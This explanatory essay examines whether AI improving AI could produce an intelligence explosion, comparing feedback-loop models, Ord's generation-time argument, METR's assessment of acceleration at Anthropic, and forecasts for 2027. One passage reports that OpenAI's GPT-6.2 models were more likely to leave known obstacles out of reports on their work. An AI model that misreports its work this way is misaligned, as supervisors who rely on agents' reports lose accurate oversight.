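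Their 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. They think the engineers overestimated their gains, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point on the index. The survey was also about people's own work, whereas research effort includes compute, which doesn't increase when engineers work faster. But the latest points have probably added more than the earlier ones did, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

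The threshold of 15% is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that the software for the whole training process becomes ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below their estimate of the actual effect. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that AI tools did not produce a runaway between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it can't show how close the loop is to the threshold now.

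### Naam's much weaker loop

In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His estimate comes from a model of the loop that uses current data and in which improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step.

Losses of this kind multiply, so the loop can fall far short of sustaining itself even if none of its three steps is especially weak. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes models 0.5% more capable, a 1% gain in capability adds 0.5% to research output, and 1% more output improves software by 0.5%. One trip around the loop then returns an eighth of the original gain, so the loop would have to be eight times stronger to sustain itself.

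Naam also relies on how AI performs in actual research. In data that OpenAI released, its models completed without help 86% of the research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. An AI that improved itself without people would have to complete long chains of tasks, including some that take people weeks or months. This is good evidence that full automation had not arrived, but weaker evidence about what would follow if it did, which r is meant to describe.

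Naam's later post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, bears more directly on r. It compares the gains from running many agents in parallel with those that models of an intelligence explosion assume. In the experiments he reviews, more agents can solve many problems faster, but the benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. The gain from a large workforce depends heavily on λ. With λ at 1.40, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about 630 times as fast, but with λ at 0.5 progress would be only ten times as fast.

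These results are a good reason to doubt that λ is above 1, though they don't measure λ. Many advances in AI software come from trying many fairly ordinary ideas, and agents that try them faster would speed up that part of research. Naam's evidence is more convincing if further progress depends on breakthroughs that copies of the same model wouldn't make, however many were running.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that they found each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that their model suggests ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out. The estimates behind the 17-month example already include a β of about 1, which means that ideas get harder to find quite quickly.

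### Why the answers differ

The three calculations are easier to compare if each is expressed as r multiplied by the percentage increase in research effort that follows from a 1% improvement in software. If this product is above 1, the loop can sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues don't state their result in this form, but it works out to about 0.56. Naam's claim would correspond to between 0.1 and 0.2 if he measures strength in a similar way.

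| Source | Situation | Evidence on what better AI adds to research | Treatment of compute | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | All research automated | None. They assume that labour grows in proportion to software quality | Left out of the 17-month example | About 1.4 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | People working with AI, 2025–26 | Capability scores and engineers' estimates of their own productivity | Part of research effort, which AI does not directly increase | About 0.56 |
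| Naam | Today's loop, though he doubts that full autonomy would be enough | Real research tasks and diminishing returns at each step | A resource that must grow exponentially to speed up progress | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The degree of automation explains much of the gap between the first two. While people do most of the research, better AI helps with only part of it, so doubling software quality falls well short of doubling the total effort. Chan and colleagues assume full automation, which removes this limit, so they can expect an explosion at that point while accepting that the loop is too weak today.

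Cunningham and colleagues' own framework also shows how much compute matters. They suggest estimating how much one more capability point adds to research effort by multiplying two numbers. The first is how much more a given number of AI researchers can do when their model gains a point, which older estimates put at roughly 15% to 30%. The second is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If that share were 100%, each point would add 15% to 30% to research effort, which is around or above their threshold. If half the money went on experiments instead, each point would add only 7.5% to 15%, and the loop would probably fall short even with no people involved.

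This makes the division of spending one of the most important unknowns in the debate. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for research, and they ask the companies to publish it. They also say the estimates of 15% to 30% are out of date and combine studies of different tasks and models.

Naam disagrees with Chan and colleagues more fundamentally, because he doesn't expect automation alone to close the gap. If extra agents add very little on hard problems, labour measured by its results won't grow in proportion to A, even when AI systems do all the work. Better agents could more than offset this if one genius is worth more than any number of mediocre researchers.

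### Linked software and hardware loops

A software feedback loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth by itself may still do so as part of a larger loop. AI can help design better chips as well as better software, and progress in either speeds up research in both. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) develop the mathematics of such linked loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*

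Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes software improve 0.7% faster and hardware 0.4% faster, while a 1% improvement in hardware makes hardware improve 0.7% faster and software 0.4% faster. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both are 1% better, both improve 1.1% faster, and progress accelerates. If the cross-effects were only 0.2%, the total would be 0.9% and progress would slow. For any number of linked fields, progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, a measure of their combined strength, is above 1.

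Chan and colleagues draw on this paper when they say that sufficiently fast automation could in principle overcome the tasks that stay hard to automate. Nobody has measured how fast automation would need to be, and a loop through hardware would run more slowly than the 17-month example.

Revenue can also create feedback loops. More capable AI earns more money, which companies spend on chips and data that make AI more capable again. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the model, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops are added together. If the software loop contributes 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute at least 0.44 for the total to reach 1. Calculating their contribution requires five further quantities, including how much a gain in capability raises output.

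The evidence for these economic loops differs between AI companies and the wider economy. The leading AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors' money pays for most of their spending, so the loop currently depends on investors' expectations as much as on sales. In the wider economy, nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives in one survey reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. More money also doesn't guarantee more chips in operation. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

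## Can progress reach infinity in finite time?

AI researchers that run on computers could speed up their own work by making computers cheaper. The machine-learning pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put this idea into two equations. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, counting people and AI systems together, with c = 1 when there are only people. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on AI researchers. Then

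dc/dt = R × x and dx/dt = 0.173 × c × x.

As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more AI systems that do research, and the larger research community lowers the price of computing faster. Human researchers alone double the computing power per dollar every four years. Once AI systems have doubled the size of the community, the doubling time falls to two years.

In this model, c reaches infinity in a finite time, however small the budget. If each year's spending could buy a second community as large as the first at the starting price, this would take about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to 10,000 human researchers would cost $100 million in 2025. If people knew how to program it by then and spent $10 million a year, c would reach infinity in about 2036.

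He didn't expect that to happen. He wrote that infinities like this one usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. He called infinity "a bit high", but thought the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI governance initiative, reduces the model to the same series as Chalmers's speed explosion. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so the number of doublings reaches infinity after four years.

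The 17-month example has the same property. Chan and colleagues stop after nine doublings, but if each further doubling also took 76% as long as the one before, the infinitely many remaining doublings would take less than two more months in total. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on such models believes progress would actually become infinite. The mathematics is still useful because it shows what would have to keep happening for progress to stay on such a curve.

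### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to know how weak the feedback could be and still produce an infinity. In his *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), people add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace and computers add to it in proportion to their power. If every new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, the model goes to infinity. Moravec thought this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete.

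Moravec therefore tried weaker assumptions. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially and does not reach infinity in finite time. If computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge, perhaps because computers become both more powerful and more numerous, knowledge does reach infinity in finite time. The threshold had to lie between these two cases, in a range where he had expected growth to stay finite.

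Four years later he came closer to finding it. The table uses formulas from Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Each quantity x starts at 1, and "log" is the natural logarithm.

| Rate of growth, dx/dt | Type of growth | x at t = 0.5 | x at t = 0.9 | x at t = 1 | x at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 20 |
| x(1 + log x) | Double exponential | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 194 million |
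| x² | Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | Infinite | – |
| x(1 + log x)² | Singular, but not hyperbolic | 2.7 | 8,100 | Infinite | – |

The double exponential in the second row grows much faster than the exponential, but it is still finite on every date. Squaring the logarithm is enough to create an asymptote, as is raising x to any power above 1. With a power of 1.01, the asymptote is at t = 100.

Ord uses a slightly simpler version of the second row, in which A grows at a rate of A log A. The percentage growth rate is proportional to log A, and so to the number of times A has already doubled. After n doublings, the next one takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, so the doubling times shrink like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These numbers approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, unlike the sum of the halving doubling times in hyperbolic growth.

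Most recent models assume that the rate of improvement is a power of A, and this choice of formula means that any faster-than-exponential growth leads to an asymptote. The rate could conceivably be proportional to A log A instead, if A researchers learn from one another and each becomes slightly more productive as the group grows. Kurzweil made the same argument in 2003 and preferred this formula because it avoids infinity. Ord considers it a narrow possibility, since duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily make growth slower.

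### Counting the cycles

The possibility becomes much wider once the equations include the time each round of improvement takes. So far, they have assumed that any gain in ability immediately speeds up the next, but real feedback works in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the feedback howl grows in steps of that length. Listeners hardly notice such short steps, but an AI developer may need months to turn a better idea into a better AI model. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time.

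With a fixed generation time, ability cannot reach infinity by any given date, because only finitely many cycles fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of the current level. The levels are then 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five cycles, more than three million. This growth is much faster than exponential, but ability stays finite. If the same feedback acted continuously, ability would reach infinity in the time one cycle takes.

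An asymptote therefore requires ever shorter cycles. Let Tₙ be the time the nth cycle takes and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … = ∞.

He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Both conditions are necessary, because only finitely many cycles finish before any given date if the cycle times have no finite sum, and ability never passes the sum of the gains if that sum is finite. Together they are sufficient, because infinitely many cycles then finish by a fixed date, and ability passes every finite level before that date.

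If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, ten cycles take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/2ⁿ years, the cycles take six months, three months, about six weeks and so on, and add up to one year. Ability then goes to infinity within that year, even if each cycle adds only one unit.

The same test gives Moravec's threshold for faster chips. If nth-generation machines are n times as fast as the first generation, the cycle times shrink as 1/n, too slowly for their sum to be finite. If they are n² times as fast, the cycle times add up to about 1.64 times the length of the first cycle, so there is an asymptote. To produce an asymptote, speed must grow at least slightly faster than n × log n.

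If cycles shrink too slowly, growth has no asymptote, however large the gain from each cycle. In one of Ord's examples, each cycle multiplies ability A by 2ᴬ, and the nth cycle takes 1/n as long as the first. Starting from 1, ability would rise to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. If the first cycle took a year, these four cycles would take a little over two years, yet there would never be an asymptote. In another example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to ability. This growth has an asymptote, but if the first cycle took a year, it would be about 100 years away, and after 90 years ability would have risen by only about 225 units. Whether a curve has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how much ability would change within a human lifetime.

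### How short a cycle can get

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can shrink generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Improving the method for a model's main training takes months. Improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, may take only seconds, but scaffolding accounts for only a tiny part of an AI system's capability. An agent that kept rewriting its own scaffold without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements.

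This is a problem for the 17-month example, in which every doubling from the third onwards takes less than the three months that a large training run can last. Developers would therefore depend heavily on avoiding or shortening such runs. Shorter runs are plausible for a while, because a method that needs half as much compute can also train the same model in half the time.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Forethought published in 2025 and described as a rough research note, estimates that retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. If the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and it lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months.

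The note appeared before Ord's paper, and nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to the paper itself. An obvious objection would be that the theorem rules out too little. A minimum generation time of one second would prevent an asymptote as surely as one of a year, but it would allow an almost unlimited explosion. In practice, the length of the minimum matters much more than whether one exists. Ord's argument still removes a reason to expect infinite progress, because the continuous models reach infinity by assuming that improvements take effect at once.

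### When only the measure goes to infinity

A quantity can grow exponentially while its logarithm grows linearly, as Thorstad's dispute with believers in an explosion showed. Ord points out that an asymptote is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. People who disagree about which of the two scales is right can therefore still agree on whether growth is singular.

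The agreement no longer holds if one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a month. Its error rate falls from 10% to zero in ten months. The average number of tasks per error is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. This is ten times the curve 10/(10 − t), and it has a true asymptote at ten months, although reliability has only reached 100%.

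Engineers use a similar measure, the mean time between failures, for many kinds of machine. Physicists met the same problem in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained a singularity at the event horizon. It took decades to establish that this singularity came from his choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remains in any coordinates.

The caution applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If a system is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, its 50% time horizon is about 69% of its mean time between failures, so the horizon goes to infinity as the failure rate falls to zero. A system with an infinite horizon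 would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be bad at learning from few examples, continuing to learn on the job or original thinking. Other systems might also solve much harder problems with far less compute.

An infinite time horizon wouldn't imply faster cycles either, because it measures how long a system can work without failing, not how fast it works. Ord lists extrapolating trends with no clear finish line among the common errors in forecasts, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He also worries that even unlimited efficiency in AI software, the quantity in the standard model, might not produce good judgement in fields where nobody can reliably score the answers. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

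### From human speed to machine speed

If generation times have a minimum and each cycle improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. As an invented example, suppose each cycle doubles ability and takes a year while people do the research. Once AI systems begin to take over the research, each cycle is 10% shorter than the last, until the cycle length reaches a minimum of one month.

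1. In the first phase, growth is exponential at human speed. Ability doubles once a year.
2. In the transition, cycles shorten and growth is faster than exponential. It takes a little over nine years and 24 doublings to get down to one month per cycle.
3. Growth is then exponential again, but at machine speed. Ability doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold a year.
4. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and growth levels off.

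Without the one-month minimum, ability would reach infinity exactly ten years after the transition began. With the minimum, ability on that date would be 8.6 billion times its starting level. The two curves are almost identical for the first nine years, so a model with an asymptote could predict most of the transition well and still be wrong about how it ends.

The machine-speed phase occurs only if cycles reach their minimum length before AI reaches its ceiling. In the example, if ability could double only nine times, growth would end after about six years, with the last cycle still taking five months. If the minimum were one day instead of one month, cycles would reach it only after about 56 doublings, and some other limit would probably have stopped growth by then. Nobody knows either the minimum or the ceiling. Ord adds that the ceiling need not be the highest intelligence that physics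 allows. Growth might stop earlier for lack of training data, or because neural networks or silicon chips have a lower limit, so two explosions could end at very different levels.

Ord's argument is a serious problem for anyone who expects a technological singularity in the mathematical sense. It also makes an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, with capabilities going to infinity in finite time, very unlikely on any measure that captures intelligence as a whole. The argument does not undermine Chan and colleagues' version of the self-improvement claim, because years of progress can fit into months without an asymptote. It also does not undermine Kurzweil's version of the trend claim, which never included an asymptote.

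An explosion can be dangerous even if growth is no faster than exponential. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord warns that safety research and public institutions might not speed up to match. Bigger jumps from one model to the next would also give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

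Measurements of current progress can't establish which kind of growth is under way. Suppose some measure of intelligence grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would have no vertical asymptote. Whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole future course of growth, and growth that starts out weak or strong may not stay that way. An estimate of r above 1 is some evidence that progress will accelerate, but not of how far the acceleration will go.

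Ord suggests tracking how the returns to research change over time, and how quickly and how far generation times fall. He thinks policymakers might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

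## How far AI now improves AI

AI's contribution to its own development can mean three things: the share of the work that AI does, how much it speeds up research, or how much it speeds up gains in capability. People often use a figure for one as if it described another. Suppose a research team spends 30 of every 100 hours writing code, and AI does 80% of that work without taking any of the team's time. The team saves 24 hours and works about 1.3 times as fast (100 ÷ 76). If later discoveries are also harder to make than earlier ones, capabilities may not rise any faster.

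### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Lines of code are a crude measure of who did the research, because a person may decide in one sentence what a thousand lines should do.

Anthropic's newer index therefore measures who leads each piece of research. Claude "leads" if it completes the work by itself and people supervise only at a high level. The share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, adds that Claude at least collaborated with researchers in more than 90% of the tasks, and that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August.

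Anthropic used its own Claude models to make these ratings of Claude. A constant bias is unlikely to explain the rise from under 1% to 26%, but the true level could still be well below 26%. The index also doesn't measure how important each task was, and people may still lead the decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. By August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to therandomarchivist. An agent that spends a day on a failed attempt adds as much to this figure as one that spends a day making a discovery.

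### Tests of whole research projects

Tests of whole research projects can show what AI achieves without help. In an early demonstration that Chan and colleagues cite, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. One accepted paper doesn't show how often the system succeeds. GPT-6, a newer system, still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

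Agents can do well on a longer project if its goal is clearly defined. In RSI Arena, a test published in October 2026, ten leading AI agents each received an untuned language model and a budget for experiments. According to therandomarchivist, all ten turned the model into a working assistant. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the starting model and a reference version that people had tuned. But the agents were repeating something developers already knew how to do.

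The TasteVal benchmark tests the harder skill of choosing which experiments to run. Performance recently doubled about every three months on a measure based on the compute used for experiments, but only every 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. The estimated rate of improvement therefore differs almost fivefold depending on the measure.

OpenAI now treats research ability as a possible danger in its own right. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, rates the new model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. A second new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach that level. A passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the first model rated "High" in this category that OpenAI has released outside the company.

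In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model counts as High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to their 2024 baseline. Full automation of AI research falls under the next level, Critical. A High rating is therefore a judgement of a model's usefulness and doesn't imply that progress has accelerated by any particular amount.

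In one of the tests, the models had to rewrite a small language model's training process to make it faster. Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%, therandomarchivist reports. These were short experiments on an H100 chip, and a change that works on a small model may not help with a large one. OpenAI also found that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That would matter a great deal in research, where a person supervising many agents depends on their reports.

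### How much faster research goes

Most figures on the speed of research are self-reported. In a spring survey by METR (2026), AI users estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, possibly because they remembered how badly people had judged AI's effect before. In a METR experiment with the tools of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

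Anthropic's staff give far higher estimates. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

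METR had criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys before. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

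Anthropic's code records provide evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from this increase that a researcher's total output must have more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried.

To see how such an estimate works, suppose research output is the square root of code multiplied by everything else a researcher does, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. If code increases eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes each line is worth as much as one written before 2025. If AI uses two lines where a person would have used one, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. Kwa states this assumption and notes that some of his colleagues disagree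 with his conclusion.

### Two measures of capability

Faster research matters to the intelligence-explosion argument only if it produces better models sooner. One way to check is to measure a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given reliability. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% reliability but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

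If the model had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The actual figure was 27 minutes, which suggests that it failed at some short tasks for reasons other than their length. A company that wants to let an agent do research unsupervised would care more about this figure than about the 50% horizon of about five hours.

METR updated the test in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing faulty ones. It had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicts that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing their reinforcement learning compute from a low starting point and could not keep that up once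 it made up a sizeable part of their budgets.

The test has since become too easy to show whether that happened. The upper end of METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 was already over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of long tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a further doubling would be hard to detect.

The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem because it combines many benchmarks and can replace those that models have mastered with harder ones. But it too becomes unreliable when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, since their ranking then depends on a few questions, some of which may be faulty. Like other measures of intelligence, it also depends on the choice of scale, so a gain of 30 points a year instead of 15 is twice as fast only on this index.

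Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration. Epoch fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to past results and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. People can invent a new type of model without much help from AI, so acceleration alone doesn't prove that AI is improving AI.

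### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Separating the two requires access to a company's internal information. METR had such access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. It held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work as equal to about two and a half people's full-time effort.

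METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate, and got several answers.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
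| Range across METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

An increase of 1.9 times means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes newer models that the company had not released. Training runs for three of them ended between July and October. Models from all developers show a smaller change, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

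The data fit a real acceleration better than a steady pace, but the size of the acceleration is much less certain. Infobae reports that METR itself warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores.

The cause is even harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times its old level without AI's help. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, and it confidently ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. They said it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts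 of model training by itself, though they saw "signs of life".

This is the best evidence so far that AI has substantially accelerated AI progress at a leading company. It is not evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration, which would have to continue without growth in outside inputs, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing, even if its growth did not speed up. A pace that has doubled also may not keep rising. METR measured how much faster scores rose, not whether the next point gained will raise research productivity by the roughly 15% that Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

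METR looked for obstacles to further AI progress and found no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, compute or data would stop it in the next 12 months, according to findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This counts against the view that a bottleneck is about to end the acceleration. However, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final assessment.

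### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

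METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the project. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. However, METR had little reason to expect what it found. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

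The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety commitments, which include an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

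METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Because the estimates are so uncertain, a rule that depends on whether an estimate is above or below 2 leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion.

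### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 researchers who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of these developments. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were at universities. The others came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profit organisations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and rules mattered most.

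Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over the research itself. They disagreed about what comes next, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Unable to picture what lay beyond such rapid self-improvement, one company researcher compared it to an event horizon and defended the word "singularity", although people mock it.

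According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal use. In the detailed results, however, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep these systems internal, while a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy mostly cited competition and scarce compute, and those who expected release cited the need for revenue. This matters because, as METR's work has since shown, outsiders who looked only at Anthropic's released models would have seen a smaller acceleration.

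The study's arguments are more useful than its percentages. Seven participants came from a search for papers on the subject and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who find the idea uninteresting were probably less likely to take part. Field and colleagues also used Claude to classify the answers behind their charts.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Several forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said all six of its researchers now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as an AI that can fully automate programming and whose research judgement matches the best human's. One of their extrapolations, which assumes the recent pace continues, gives a 65% chance of such an AI by the end of 2027.

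Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had considered 2028 the more likely year for full recursive self-improvement. In October he switched to 2027 after new results on AI's scientific creativity and judgement, therandomarchivist reports. Chan and colleagues are slightly more cautious, citing tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

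These forecasts agree more closely than their evidence justifies, because they draw on much of the same material. The AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly because of METR's assessment, which covers one company and leaves out most of its best evidence. In another forecast, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's index of research that Claude leads. He predicts that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. But the index covers only a few months, and the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first.

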